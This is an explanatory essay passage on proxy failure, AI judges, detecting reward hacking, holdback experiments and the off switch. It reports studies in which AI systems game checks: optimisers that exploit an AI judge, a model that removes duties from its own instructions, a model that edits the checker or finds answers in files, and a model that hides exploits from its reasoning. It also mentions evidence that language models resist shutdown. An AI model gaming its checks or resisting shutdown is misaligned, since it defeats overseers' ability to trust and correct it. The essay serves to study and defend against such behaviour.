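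A third possibility is to judge by the values people would hold after reflection, if they knew the relevant facts, had time to think and were under no pressure. This could count Nguyen's love of climbing as a gain and a manipulated taste as a loss. But nobody can observe these values. People who start from captured values may only refine them through reflection, and people with different starting points may never agree. An overseer could also claim that people would endorse the overseer's own preferences on reflection.

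An overseer can often act without settling this. If recent papers are worse by both the earlier and the present standard, the department should stop. If they are worse by only one standard, it can ask whether the staff have reasons for their new view that would have persuaded them before the rule existed. It can also ask whether they changed their minds after seeing short papers help other researchers, or only once their promotion depended on writing them.

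How people feel about their work is also evidence. Nguyen, drawing on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, treats boredom and dread as signs that a person's values don't suit them, and interest as a sign that they do. But people whose values have been captured can still be enthusiastic, so an overseer can learn more from boredom than from enthusiasm.

If the answers remain unclear, the choice depends on which mistake would do more harm. The department can suspend its promotion rule for a year without losing much, even if the staff turn out to have learned something. If it keeps the rule, it may soon have no staff who remember why originality seemed important.

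### Evidence from outside the process

The simplest protection is to write the standard down before optimisation begins. General terms aren't enough, because people can keep the words "original" and "significant" while changing how they apply them. The department should include examples, such as 60 pairs of papers, with a note of which paper in each pair the staff think is better and why.

A few years later, the staff can judge the same pairs again without seeing their old answers. Suppose they preferred the more original paper in 80% of the pairs at the start and in 50% now. If the two rounds are treated as independent samples, the margin of error on the 30-point fall is about ±16 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. This shows that their standard has changed, but not that the new one is worse.

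Agreeing on a written standard can itself narrow people's values. Nguyen calls this *value swamping* and gives an example from his own university, where the humanities departments united against budget cuts. They settled on targets for the number and diversity of staff. He would have liked to push for creative work too, but the group had no way to track it over the years. A committee writing a standard for research will also tend to keep what everyone can check. Examples help because people can agree that one paper is better than another without agreeing on a definition.

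The department can also ask judges who have not been exposed to the rule, such as scholars at universities that don't count papers. If these outsiders agreed with the staff about the 60 pairs at the start but disagree now, and their own answers haven't changed, the rule is a likely cause. For an AI system, the equivalent judges are people who haven't used it. Outside judges may not understand local circumstances, such as why a department near a fishing port publishes so many short reports on fish stocks. They may also be less independent than they seem. When the law school rankings appeared, public opinion shifted along with the students', so someone who had never applied to law school could still have been influenced by the ranking.

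People who have left the department can help because they know it but no longer work under the rule. A former colleague may say they realised only after leaving how little they had enjoyed writing their last five papers. But those who leave are often the ones who were unhappy with the rule, and they may blame it for other disappointments. The department should give most weight to people who left for unrelated reasons, such as retirement or a partner's job, and compare their answers with those of people who left before the rule began. Some people will still judge by the new standard after leaving, so their approval of the rule is weaker evidence than their regret.

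The department can also test current staff after a term without the publication count. It would have to stop showing them the count as well as stop rewarding it, because a measure can affect people's judgement even when their pay doesn't depend on it. The staff could then go back to the 60 pairs and explain each choice in writing. If their old preferences return, the count was probably sustaining the new ones. If they don't, the staff may have changed their minds for good reasons, or one term may have been too short.

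## Use AI systems as judges, and know their limits

The department could also ask an AI system to judge the 60 pairs of papers. A fixed version of the system would apply the same standard every year, whereas the promotion rule might cause the staff's standard to drift. The system could also read every paper the department publishes instead of a sample of 20. But its verdicts are another proxy, and anyone who optimises for them will find out what the system overlooks.

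Besides using AI systems to judge outputs, developers can examine a system during training for signs that it is about to exploit its reward. They can also design a system to treat its reward as uncertain evidence about what people want.

### Where AI judges go wrong

AI judges are usually right in clear cases. In a classification task in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), they were right about 96% of the time overall, but only about 60% to 75% on ambiguous cases, depending on the model and the prompt. With the basic prompt, 359 of their 406 mistakes were on ambiguous cases.

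The judges' lower accuracy on ambiguous cases matters because optimisation changes the mix of cases. The figures imply that only about 8% of the verdicts concerned ambiguous cases. If optimisation raised that share to half, overall accuracy would fall from about 97% to 81%, even if the judges remained as accurate as before on each kind of case.

Accuracy falls much further if the optimiser selects for the judge's mistakes. In the five-answer example, a judge might be wrong only about e, which appears once in 200 answers, and give it the top score. Before optimisation, this judge is right 99.5% of the time. If the system returns whichever of 256 answers the judge scores highest, 72% of the returned answers are e, and the judge is right about only the other 28%.

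*Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) examines an AI judge that checked database queries written by another AI system. The paper measures the judge's agreement with human verdicts by kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.42 on 200 random questions but only 0.04 on 234 questions that the judge had flagged. Selecting only flagged questions lowers kappa automatically, because the verdicts hardly vary. But a newer model scored 0.63 on the same questions, so an AI judge could agree with people about them. None of four rewritten prompts raised the old judge's kappa to that level.

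AI judges are especially bad at noticing what is missing, which is a serious weakness if the proxy leaves something out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested an AI judge on AI-written clinical notes. The judge flagged 16.4% of the cases with an omission and 12.1% of those without one. If half of all notes had an omission, a flag would raise the probability of one only from 50% to 58%.

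The judge's original instructions were to ignore omissions. Deleting that instruction reduced the share of omissions it detected to 13.1%, while asking it to look for omissions raised the share to 25.6% without increasing false alarms. The department should therefore give an AI judge its written list of features at risk and ask about each one, though the judge will probably still miss a lot.

### When a system optimises against an AI judge

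*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running AI systems that rewrite their own instructions. In one, an AI reviewer looks for defects in contracts and explains each one. An AI judge compares the explanations with those of human reviewers. An optimiser then rewrites the AI reviewer's instructions and keeps the versions that score best.

The optimiser changed the instructions so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of standard terms that the judge scored highly. This revised prompt raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% without making the reviewer any more precise. Wahi could not have detected the lack of improvement from the judge's scores alone, but the tests also compared the reviewer's decision on each clause with a human's, and the preamble had no effect on that comparison.

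In another case, the work did get worse. A software error had labelled a contract as compliant even though it lacked mandatory tax clauses. The reviewer correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge relied on the label and counted the report as a mistake. The optimiser then removed the tax rules from the reviewer's instructions. The score rose because the reviewer had stopped doing part of its job, which makes this a full proxy failure.

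Better instructions for the judge helped less than one might expect. Wahi tried six versions on 54 collections of code, comparing the judge's scores out of 5 with reference scores:

| Instructions for the judge | Exact matches out of 54 | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25 | 0.67 |
| Four attempts with clearer definitions, extra rules or checks | 23 to 25 | 0.65 to 0.72 |
| Reasons before the score instead of after | 28 | 0.57 |

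Wahi concludes that constraining what a judge can do works better than telling it what to value. The smaller average error supports this somewhat, but the three extra matches could easily be due to chance. Also, a model supplied 39 of the 54 reference scores, so this test mostly measures agreement between AI systems.

A more reliable safeguard is for developers to include test cases that no honest review could pass, and investigate whenever a system passes one. This idea came from an accident. One case in a set of 47 had a faulty answer key, which required the reviewer to flag an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. In some runs the system passed all 47 cases because it had found the answers in files on its computer. Without access to those files, it passed only 32. A system that cheats selectively could still escape detection by not cheating on the impossible cases.

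Wahi now uses AI judges only as advisers. Fixed checks can reject a change that an AI reviewer has approved, and the optimiser must undo any change that lowers the pass rate in a new test. In about 50 rounds, these safeguards rejected or reversed 13 changes. In six cases, the AI reviewer had approved a change that made the results worse, once reducing the pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. But for free-form work, an AI judge also marks the new test, so a change that fools this judge could still survive.

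Most of Wahi's test sets contained fewer than 20 cases, each result comes from a single run, and all the systems belong to one family of models, so the percentages are imprecise. The main lesson still holds, because each incident shows a particular way a score can rise without the work improving.

### Checking every record cheaply

Reading everything with a large AI model can be expensive. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* tested a much smaller detector, with 14 million parameters, trained on a laptop. The detector reads records of AI agents doing tasks on a computer and estimates whether the agents cheated.

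The table shows the share of cheating each detector caught when it wrongly flagged 5% of honest records. AUC is the probability that a detector rates a random cheating record as more suspicious than a random honest one.

| Detector | Text it could read | Cheating caught | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large judge | Actions and reasoning | 71.3% | 0.951 |
| Small detector | Actions and reasoning | 90.6% | 0.965 |
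| Large judges | Actions only | 44.0% | 0.917 |
| Small detector | Actions only | 8.5% | 0.621 |
| Small detector retrained for this | Actions only | 22.8% | 0.763 |

Only the two rows with reasoning use the same 442 records. The small detector caught 83.0% on a harder set of 690 records, which included some from agents that had refused to cheat.

The researchers estimate that the judge costs about one US cent per record, and the small detector about a ten-thousandth of a cent. At those rates, ten million records would cost about $100,000 with the judge and $10 with the detector. These estimates are rough, and they compare the price of the judge with only the cost of electricity for the detector.

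When cheating is rare, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms. If 100 out of 10,000 records involve cheating, the small detector would flag 83 of them along with 495 honest ones, so about six alarms in seven would be false. It could still save a lot of work, since a large judge or a person would only have to read 578 records instead of 10,000. But they would not see the 17 cases that the detector missed.

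The results without reasoning show how much the small detector depends on what agents write about their plans. The detector may also have partly learned to recognise text rewritten by AI. The cheating agents had instructions to cheat, and an AI system rewrote their messages to remove references to those instructions. The dataset's description mentions no such rewriting of the honest records.

For code, hidden tests are another inexpensive filter. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking in programming, suggests using them first to reduce calls to an AI judge. But some agents cheated and still failed some of the visible tests, so an overseer who checks only successful runs will miss some cheating.

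### Stress-testing the judge

An overseer can look for a judge's weaknesses before optimisation starts. In an *evaluator stress test*, they change something that should not affect quality and see whether the score changes. Wahi could have added the standard terms to some poor explanations. If more of them then passed, the judge's weakness would have been obvious.

The same method can show how much of an apparent improvement is real. Suppose optimisation raises the average score of a set of explanations from 0.60 to 0.90. If the overseer removes only the preamble and the score falls to 0.65, five-sixths of the gain depended on the preamble. The remaining 0.05 may be a real improvement or may come from another trick. Someone also has to check that the preamble contained nothing useful.

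The small detector passed one stress test and failed others. Removing or shuffling the formatting of the records lowered its AUC by at most 0.005. But when an AI system rewrote the reasoning in 30 cheating records in neutral language, without changing what the agents did, the detector missed seven of them. In a short text the researchers constructed to look innocent, changing a single token (a word or part of a word) raised the detector's estimated probability of cheating from 0.3% to 88%.

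A judge that passes a stress test is reliable only against the changes the testers tried, and an optimiser that makes thousands of attempts will try others.

### Early signs inside a model

A model may learn how to exploit its reward before it starts to do so regularly. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) looked for this early sign in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (PRIME). They trained a language model to solve programming problems and rewarded it for passing an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes. They used a complete set of tests, held out of training, as a stand-in for true utility.

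During training, the researchers repeatedly showed the model the same set of solutions. They asked it whether each one solved the problem, whether the incomplete tests would accept it, and how a wrong solution could pass. Two AI judges rated the replies from 0 to 5. The PRIME score is the share of known cheating solutions for which the model's replies scored at least 4 on all three questions.

| Training step | What happened |
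|---|---|
| 27 | The model's ability to assess correctness passed a set threshold |
| 47 | Its ability to predict what the tests accept did the same |
| About 100 | Its pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% |
| 103 | Its ability to explain an exploit passed the threshold |
| 124 | The PRIME score passed 0.35 |
| 164 | Sustained cheating began, with at least 25% of solutions cheating |

By the end, the model passed 86% of the incomplete tests but only 12% of the complete ones.

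The PRIME score rose about 40 steps before sustained cheating, but about 24 steps after performance on the complete tests peaked. An overseer who stopped when the score rose would have missed the peak but avoided most of the decline. The signs at steps 27 and 47 came early enough to catch the peak, but they are hard to interpret because an honest programmer also needs to know whether a solution is correct and whether the tests will accept it.

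The score did predict some later cheating that current behaviour could not. Among versions of the model that cheated less than 5% of the time, those with a high score were cheating 37% of the time 20 steps later. Versions that already cheated 15% to 30% of the time but had a low score were cheating only 25% of the time after the same number of steps.

When Beigi and colleagues began to reward the model for passing the complete tests, cheating fell from 40% to 3%, but the PRIME score hardly changed. After they restored the loopholes, sustained cheating returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. So when a developer repairs a proxy and the cheating stops, the model may still be able to exploit the old one.

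To check the AI judges' ratings, people reviewed 100 examples for each of the three questions and agreed with the judges 92% of the time. The researchers also found patterns in the model's internal activity that corresponded to its replies. Suppressing these patterns reduced cheating by 26 percentage points and barely affected the model's programming ability on a separate test, which suggests the patterns help cause the cheating. But suppressing them also reduced partly correct solutions.

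The threshold of 0.35 applies to these runs, and nobody has shown that it works elsewhere. The score also requires a set of solutions already known to cheat, which the complete tests identified here.

Beigi and colleagues contrast their method with the *cluster separation index*, which Miao and colleagues proposed in 2024. The index examines the reward model instead of the model in training. A reward model converts each answer into a long list of numbers before scoring it, and the index detects new answers whose numbers are far from those of earlier ones. These answers may be a sign that a new kind of high-scoring answer has appeared. But a better kind of answer could also be far from the old ones, so validating the index requires independently judging whether the distant answers are worse.

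### A system that doubts its proxy

A system could treat its proxy as evidence of what its designer wants, rather than as the goal itself. Hadfield-Menell and other researchers proposed this approach in 2017 as *inverse reward design*, where the proxy is the reward the designer wrote. The strength of that evidence depends on the situations in which the designer tested the reward.

For example, a designer wants a delivery robot to be quick, so they subtract a point for every minute a trip takes. In a new district, a trip takes 4 minutes if the robot drives through a flower bed and 7 if it drives around. If the robot takes its reward literally, it will drive through the flower bed.

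Suppose the robot starts with a 50% probability that the designer would count a crushed flower bed as a loss of 20 points. The designer tested the robot where there were no flower beds, so they would have written the same reward whether or not they cared about flowers. The missing penalty is no evidence either way, so the probability stays at 50%. Driving through has an expected value of −4 − (0.5 × 20) = −14, and driving around has a value of −7, so the robot goes around.

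If the test routes had included flower beds, the missing penalty would be stronger evidence that the designers don't care about flowers. Suppose designers who care would forget the penalty 5% of the time, while those who don't would leave it out 95% of the time. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that flowers matter falls to 5%. Driving through then has an expected value of −5, so the robot drives through.

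This kind of doubt helps only with features the system can represent. In the two-feature example, true utility is happiness plus beauty. Suppose the system thinks that beauty may count as much as happiness or not at all, and maximises the expected value:

| Probability that beauty counts | Final state (happiness, beauty) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 |
| 10% | (4.18, 0.86) | 5.05 |
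| 50% | (3.74, 2.74) | 6.47 |
| 100% | (3.32, 3.32) | 6.64 |

A system that assigns even a small probability to beauty mattering preserves some of it, and one that assigns a probability of about one half loses very little. But a system with no concept of beauty ends up in the first row, however uncertain it is about other things. It may be unsure how much happiness matters, but more happiness is better under every goal it considers, and none of those goals gives it a reason to keep any beauty.

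Designers can partly allow for unknown features by making a system tend to avoid large changes from the present. This would protect beauty even if nobody had specified it, but it would also discourage changes that are entirely good.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) describes a system that keeps several estimates of each action's value and measures how much raters disagree about the action's reward. The system gives the reward less weight when the estimates or the raters disagree widely. In small simulated grid worlds with simulated raters, this reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6%.

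The method assumes that disagreement among raters limits how wrong the proxy can be on average. This is reasonable if errors come from unfamiliar situations or ambiguous instructions. It fails if a bad answer persuades every rater, as an ensemble of reward models fails when its members share a mistake.

### Testing detectors where the truth is known

Researchers can measure how well a detector works only in cases where they know the true reward, but overseers need detectors for cases where the true reward is unknown. A detector can therefore do very well in tests and still fail in actual use.

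*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task where it is easy to check whether a model really solved the problem. The model receives some numbers and has to combine them to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, it could write 3 × 5 + 7. The model can also edit the problem and the program that checks its answer, so it could change the target to 15 and write 3 + 5 + 7, or make the checker accept every answer. The proxy is whether the checker accepts the answer, and the true reward is whether the answer solves the *original* problem.

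This setting is unusual because it has loopholes and researchers can count every instance of cheating exactly. In ordinary mathematics problems, checking the final answer leaves few loopholes to study. Realistic programming tasks have loopholes, but measuring the true reward takes a lot of effort and judgement.

Their results show that a detector can work on one model and fail on another. One model, which they first trained on examples from another AI system, cheated in 96.3% of cases, always by editing the checker. A smaller model without this first stage cheated in 60.7% of cases, always by changing the target. A detector that looked for edits to the checker would catch all of the larger model's cheating and none of the smaller model's.

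The examples also show why it matters if a detector misses a few cases. The researchers had kept only examples that passed the checker, which was the proxy. This removed failed attempts but kept successful cheating, which made up about 1.2% of the remaining examples. After training on these examples and then on the proxy reward, several models cheated most of the time, though others did not.

Khalifa and colleagues used an AI judge to find out whether the models also cheated on other programming tasks. The judge looked for specific kinds of cheating, such as copying answers from the visible tests. The researchers checked how valid its judgements were, but outside their testbed they no longer had the exact measure that made the original results convincing.

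*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) presents six detectors. On 2,156 episodes labelled by experts, the detectors found 81.7% of the reward hacking, and 78.4% of the episodes they flagged did involve it. But two of the six need the true reward as an input, so they are useful only for research in simulated worlds.

Using a detector can also make its record out of date. Suppose it catches 80% of familiar kinds of cheating and none of an unfamiliar kind. There are 100 ways to cheat, of which 10 are unfamiliar. In each round, developers eliminate whatever the detector catches, and no new ways appear:

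| Round | Ways to cheat at the start | Ways caught | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 72 | 72% |
| 2 | 28 | 14 | 51% |
| 3 | 14 | 3 | 21% |

(The figures are rounded.) All 10 unfamiliar ways to cheat are still there, and the detector is exactly as good as before at catching each kind of cheating. But the number of alarms falls from 72 to 3, so the problem seems almost solved.

A detector that relies on a model's reasoning may also do worse on a newer model than its earlier results suggest. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become less monitorable, meaning that an overseer can learn less from it about what the system is doing. In the PRIME experiment, the model's written reasoning left out about a third of the exploits that the model could explain when asked.

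Developers can partly address this by testing detectors on loopholes their designers have never seen and keeping at least one detector out of training. They also need people to read a random sample of records that no detector flagged. If those people find cheating, developers learn about a kind their tests left out.

### Which human difficulties remain

Unlike a person, an AI judge doesn't get tired and has no career that depends on the promotion rule. It can also judge an old paper again without remembering its earlier verdict, which people can't do reliably. In Wahi's experience, repeating the same test usually changed the result for at most one case.

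But consistency also makes a judge easier to exploit. Confident prose may sway one scholar and not another, whereas every copy of an AI judge has the same weaknesses, and an optimiser can query it thousands of times until it finds them. Developers may also replace the judge with a new version, and then new scores can't be compared directly with old ones, just as when a school changes its test.

Human and AI judges share other limits. Neither can learn from a paper how the department treats its students, whether the work will last or how much originality is worth compared with output. Polished but empty work can fool both. AI judges trained on human ratings may inherit the raters' mistakes, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that a system trained on an AI judge's feedback can learn to exploit that judge's blind spots.

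The department could therefore have an AI judge compare every new paper with the author's earlier ones and pass the most similar pairs to outside scholars. The scholars should also read a random sample of the rest, and nobody should use the judge's scores for promotions. This would find repetitive papers that a small audit would miss. But even if the judge correctly found that papers had become more repetitive, the papers alone would not show whether the promotion rule was the cause.

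## Find the cause and decide whether to stop

Suppose outside scholars rate a university's papers at 70 out of 100 on average. The university then adopts a promotion rule that counts publications, and two years later the average is 66. The papers have got worse, but the rule may not be the cause. The university may also have cut its library budget or lost some of its best researchers. To judge the rule, the overseer needs to know how good the papers would have been without it.

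A *holdback group* gives an estimate. This is a randomly chosen part of the population that the optimisation does not touch, such as half of the university's researchers. Here are two possible results:

| | Before | Under the rule | Holdback group | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions get worse | 70 | 66 | 64 | +2 |
| Conditions get better | 70 | 73 | 76 | −3 |

When conditions get worse, other causes lower the ratings by 6 points and the rule raises them by 2, so they fall by 4. When conditions get better, other causes raise the ratings by 6 points and the rule lowers them by 3, so they rise by 3. An overseer who watched only the researchers under the rule, and ended the rule if their ratings fell, would therefore end it when it helps and keep it when it does harm.

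The ratings must come from an independent measure or an audit, because researchers under the rule would probably publish more in both cases. The holdback group must also be large enough to detect the effect. Suppose the university has 800 researchers, whose ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points. If it exempts 400 of them, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about ±1.4 points, so a 2-point difference would be hard to attribute to chance. If it exempts only 50, the margin is ±2.9 points, and a 2-point difference could easily be chance.

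Even if something else caused the fall, the overseer can't assume the proxy is still safe to use. Neth points out that unrelated changes can also create conditions where a proxy stops working. For example, publication count might be a fair guide to good research until several new journals start accepting almost anything.

### Effects that spill over

The comparison is inaccurate if the optimisation also affects the holdback group. Suppose researchers under the rule persuade exempt colleagues to rush their joint papers. When conditions improve, this might lower the holdback group's average from 76 to 74, and the rule would then seem to do 1 point of harm instead of 3. Similarly, users of a social network who have an unoptimised feed still see posts written to do well in the optimised one.

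Competition can make a useless rule look good. Suppose researchers under the rule gain 4 points by booking laboratory time that their exempt colleagues would have used, and those colleagues lose 4 points. Comparing the two groups shows a gain of 8 points, although the university as a whole has gained nothing.

The usual remedy is to assign whole departments at random, so that most people who affect each other are in the same group. This requires more people, because colleagues tend to resemble each other. The number needed is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of researchers in each department and r is the correlation between two colleagues' ratings. With 20 researchers per department and a correlation of 0.1, the university would need 2.9 times as many researchers.

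The university can also look for spillovers by exempting a larger share of researchers in some departments than in others. If exempt researchers do worse where more of their colleagues are under the rule, the rule is probably affecting them too.

### When there is no holdback group

Even if the university has decided to apply the rule everywhere, it can introduce the rule in a few departments at a time, in random order. The departments still waiting serve as a temporary holdback group. This comparison ends when the last department joins, which may be too soon to detect slow effects.

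If everyone is already under the rule, the overseer can lift it for a random group. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar experiment, in which people deactivated their Facebook accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm election. Compared with people who kept their accounts, they spent more time with family and friends, but also more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news, held less polarised political views and reported greater well-being. Even a randomised experiment may therefore not show whether true utility rose, because that depends on how much each of these changes matters.

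The break also led people to use Facebook much less afterwards and to put a lower monetary value on it. An overseer who had asked them for that value before the break would have got a higher figure.

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger experiment before the 2020 presidential election. The researchers offered a random 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. At the end, everyone reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

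| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Improvement in emotional state from the longer break | 0.060 standard deviations | 0.041 standard deviations |
| p-value on its own | below 0.01 | 0.016 |
| p-value after adjusting for the study's many other outcomes | below 0.01 | 0.14 |

(A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the longer break had no effect.)

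The Facebook result is unlikely to be chance, while the Instagram result is less certain. Both effects are small. If emotional state follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the longer Facebook break would feel better than one from the shorter break about 51.7% of the time. For comparison, the average psychological treatment in one review improved emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations.

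Nobody could detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations by thinking about their own mood. An experiment would need about 4,400 people in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting it. But a small average effect can matter a lot when hundreds of millions of people use a product.

The experiment covers only people who were willing to leave for the payment and knew they were in a study. Their friends also stayed on the platform, so the effect could differ if many users left at once. People who left Facebook moved most of the time they saved to other smartphone apps, and people who left Instagram moved all of it. The study therefore mostly compares these platforms with other apps. If those apps do similar harm, the study would understate the harm of all of them.

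It also doesn't isolate the effect of optimisation, because people who deactivated Facebook lost the whole product, including their contact with friends. To isolate it, a company would have to turn off only the optimised ranking for a random group of users.

Without random assignment, the university could compare itself with a similar one that doesn't have the rule. If its own ratings fell by 4 points and the other university's fell by 6, the rule seems to have helped by 2 points. This is correct only if both universities' ratings would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Checking whether their ratings moved together in earlier years helps, but something else may have affected one of them since then, such as hiring a brilliant group of researchers.

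Such comparisons can mislead badly. When Allcott and colleagues applied standard non-experimental methods to their Facebook and Instagram data, the results were biased in unpredictable directions, so an overseer can't correct for the bias with a standard adjustment. Allcott and colleagues also cite a study which found that Facebook's arrival at American colleges in 2004 and 2005 worsened students' mental health. That study had no randomly chosen holdback group, but its researchers could compare students before and after the site arrived. Facebook had no news feed then, so even a correct result may not apply to the product people use now.

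### Combining the evidence

The single department that first adopted the publication count can't run a large experiment. It can instead use Bayes' theorem to combine the evidence from its audits, its staff's complaints and a rough comparison with departments elsewhere.

Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 20% chance that the optimisation is lowering true utility. An audit raises the alarm in 60% of cases where it is and 10% of cases where it isn't. In 100 such situations, we would expect:

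| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation is lowering true utility | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Optimisation is not lowering it | 8 | 72 | 80 |

After an alarm, the probability of harm is 12/20, or 60%. If the audit raises no alarm, it is 8/80, or 10%.

Whether 60% is high enough to stop depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose missing a fall is three times as bad as stopping needlessly. If the probability of harm is p, the expected loss is 3p from continuing and 1 − p from stopping. These are equal when p is 25%, so the overseer should stop above that, even if they think the optimisation is probably harmless.

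The same figures give the value of the audit. Without it, the best choice is to continue, since the 20% chance of a fall is below the threshold for stopping, and the expected loss is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. With it, the overseer misses 8 falls and stops needlessly 8 times in 100 situations, so the expected loss is (8 × 3 + 8)/100 = 0.32. The audit is therefore worth doing if the loss from running it is at most 0.28 times the loss from a needless stop.

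An overseer will rarely know an alarm's error rates exactly, but may not need to. Here, an alarm is enough to justify stopping if it is at least a third more likely when the optimisation is doing harm than when it isn't. The starting probability can matter more. If the overseer had started at 5% instead of 20%, the same alarm would raise the probability of harm to only 24%, just below the threshold. Someone who introduced the rule may be tempted to choose a low starting figure after hearing the alarm, so the overseer should write down the probability and the threshold beforehand.

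A second alarm is useful only to the extent that it adds new information. Suppose two alarms have the error rates above, but both rely on reward models with the same blind spot, so that the second always repeats the first. Here is what the overseer would conclude by treating them as independent, and what they should conclude:

| What the alarms show | Probability of harm if independent | Correct probability |
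|---|---|---|
| Both go off | 90% | 60% |
| Neither goes off | 5% | 10% |

If half of the second alarm's readings merely repeated the first and the rest were independent, two alarms would give about 69%.

With a threshold of 25%, the overseer would stop after two alarms whether they used the correct figure or the mistaken one. But suppose stopping meant closing a programme that the university could never restart, so that a needless stop was three times as bad as a missed fall. The threshold would then be 75%, and the mistaken figure of 90% would lead the overseer to close a programme they should keep. The error can be more dangerous when neither alarm goes off. If a missed fall were 15 times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold would be about 6%. The overseer would continue because of the mistaken figure of 5%, although they should stop because the correct figure is 10%.

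When two alarms are independent and only one goes off, the probability of harm is 40%. This is still above 25%, so the other alarm's silence isn't enough to justify continuing.

### Pause, roll back or change the proxy

Once overseers decide to act, they can pause the optimisation, return to an earlier state or optimise something else. In the two-feature example, where true utility is happiness plus beauty, suppose the overseer detects the fall at (4, 2):

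| Response | State it leads to | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 |
| Pause | (4, 2) | 6 |
| Roll back to the start | (3, 3) | 6 |
| Roll back to the best state on the route | (3.58, 3) | 6.58 |
| Add beauty to the proxy with the right weight, then continue | (3.32, 3.32) | 6.64 |

Pausing prevents further losses and gives people time to investigate, but it doesn't undo earlier losses. If the developer pauses only the training of the next version, a harmful product stays in use.

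A rollback undoes every change, so nobody needs to know which one did the harm. It requires an earlier state that people can still return to. A developer can keep a copy of every version of an AI system, but a department can't bring back staff who resigned or give doctoral students the supervision they missed.

Changing the proxy offers the most benefit but requires the most knowledge. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's scheme, a person checks the state of the world at regular intervals and either gives the system a new proxy or turns it off. To reach the best state, each proxy must cover only the features with the highest and lowest sensitivity at that time, and the system must leave all the others unchanged.

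Their recommendation system, with its revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community well-being (D), shows how this works. The lowest feature there always has the highest sensitivity, because it adds most true utility per unit of resources. If the system fully optimises each proxy before the next change, the results are:

| Proxy | State (A, B, C, D) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
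| None yet | (2, 2, 6, 6) | 16 |
| A + C | (5.48, 2, 5.48, 6) | 18.95 |
| B + D | (5.48, 4.47, 5.48, 4.47) | 19.90 |
| A + B | (5, 5, 5.48, 4.47) | 19.95 |
| C + D | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |

Four incomplete proxies, one after another, lead to the best feasible state. Optimising A + B throughout would have ended at 14.14.

Neth objects that, as the table also shows, the designers must know that well-being is the least sensitive feature to choose the second proxy, and must measure well-being to optimise it, though well-being was extremely hard to measure in the first place. Neth also objects that they must keep well-being constant while optimising other features, and that the proof relies on compactness.

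Most of the difference in true utility comes from keeping the unmeasured feature constant. If the designers can't measure well-being but can keep it at 6, they can reach a true utility of at most 19.86 by adjusting the other three features, compared with the 17.32 the system ends at when it is free to sacrifice well-being for them.

If the system is free to reduce features that its proxy omits, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can guarantee an improvement only near the current state. People then have to change the proxy before the system moves too far from that state, so the system must not change the world faster than they can react. This scheme can therefore fail if an alarm comes late, even if every proxy was right when people chose it.

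Neth accepts the broader lesson that people can sometimes avoid proxy failure by changing the proxy, even if they can't find the ideal one. The department could add the scholars' ratings of originality to its promotion rule, though it would then need a new independent measure.

Neth notes that there may also be legal or institutional reasons to continue. The department might have promised its staff that the rule would last for five years. Before adopting the rule, the department should decide who can suspend it, and should choose someone whose reputation doesn't depend on the rule's success.

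### The off switch

All these responses work only if the overseer can stop the optimisation. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the system stops changing the world as soon as it receives an "off" signal. They stress that the scheme depends on people keeping this ability.

Neth warns that an AI system might not let people switch it off. He cites the *off-switch game*, which Hadfield-Menell and others published in 2017, and his later paper, *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. He also notes some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though it's unclear how much of this is role-play.

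A system that maximises a fixed proxy has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it would then score no more points. If a system is uncertain what people want, it may have a reason to let them decide. Suppose it assigns a plan a 60% chance of being worth 10 to people and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Carrying out the plan regardless has an expected value of 2. If a person who knows the plan's value can switch the system off when the plan is harmful, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the system does better to let the person switch it off.

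This reason gets weaker if the overseer makes mistakes. If they are wrong 25% of the time, leaving the decision to them is worth 3.5. If they are wrong 40% of the time, it's worth 2, the same as ignoring them. A system that is 95% sure its plan is good would expect 9 from going ahead and only 8.5 from leaving the decision to an overseer who is wrong 10% of the time.

An overseer who is bad at detecting falls in true utility may find it harder to stop even a system that aims to do what is best for people. The system might also misjudge how reliable the overseer is, or doubt that the overseer's decisions reveal what people want. Developers therefore can't rely on the system's uncertainty alone to keep the off switch working. Still, Neth thinks this problem is arguably easier than constructing the best proxy for every state of the world.

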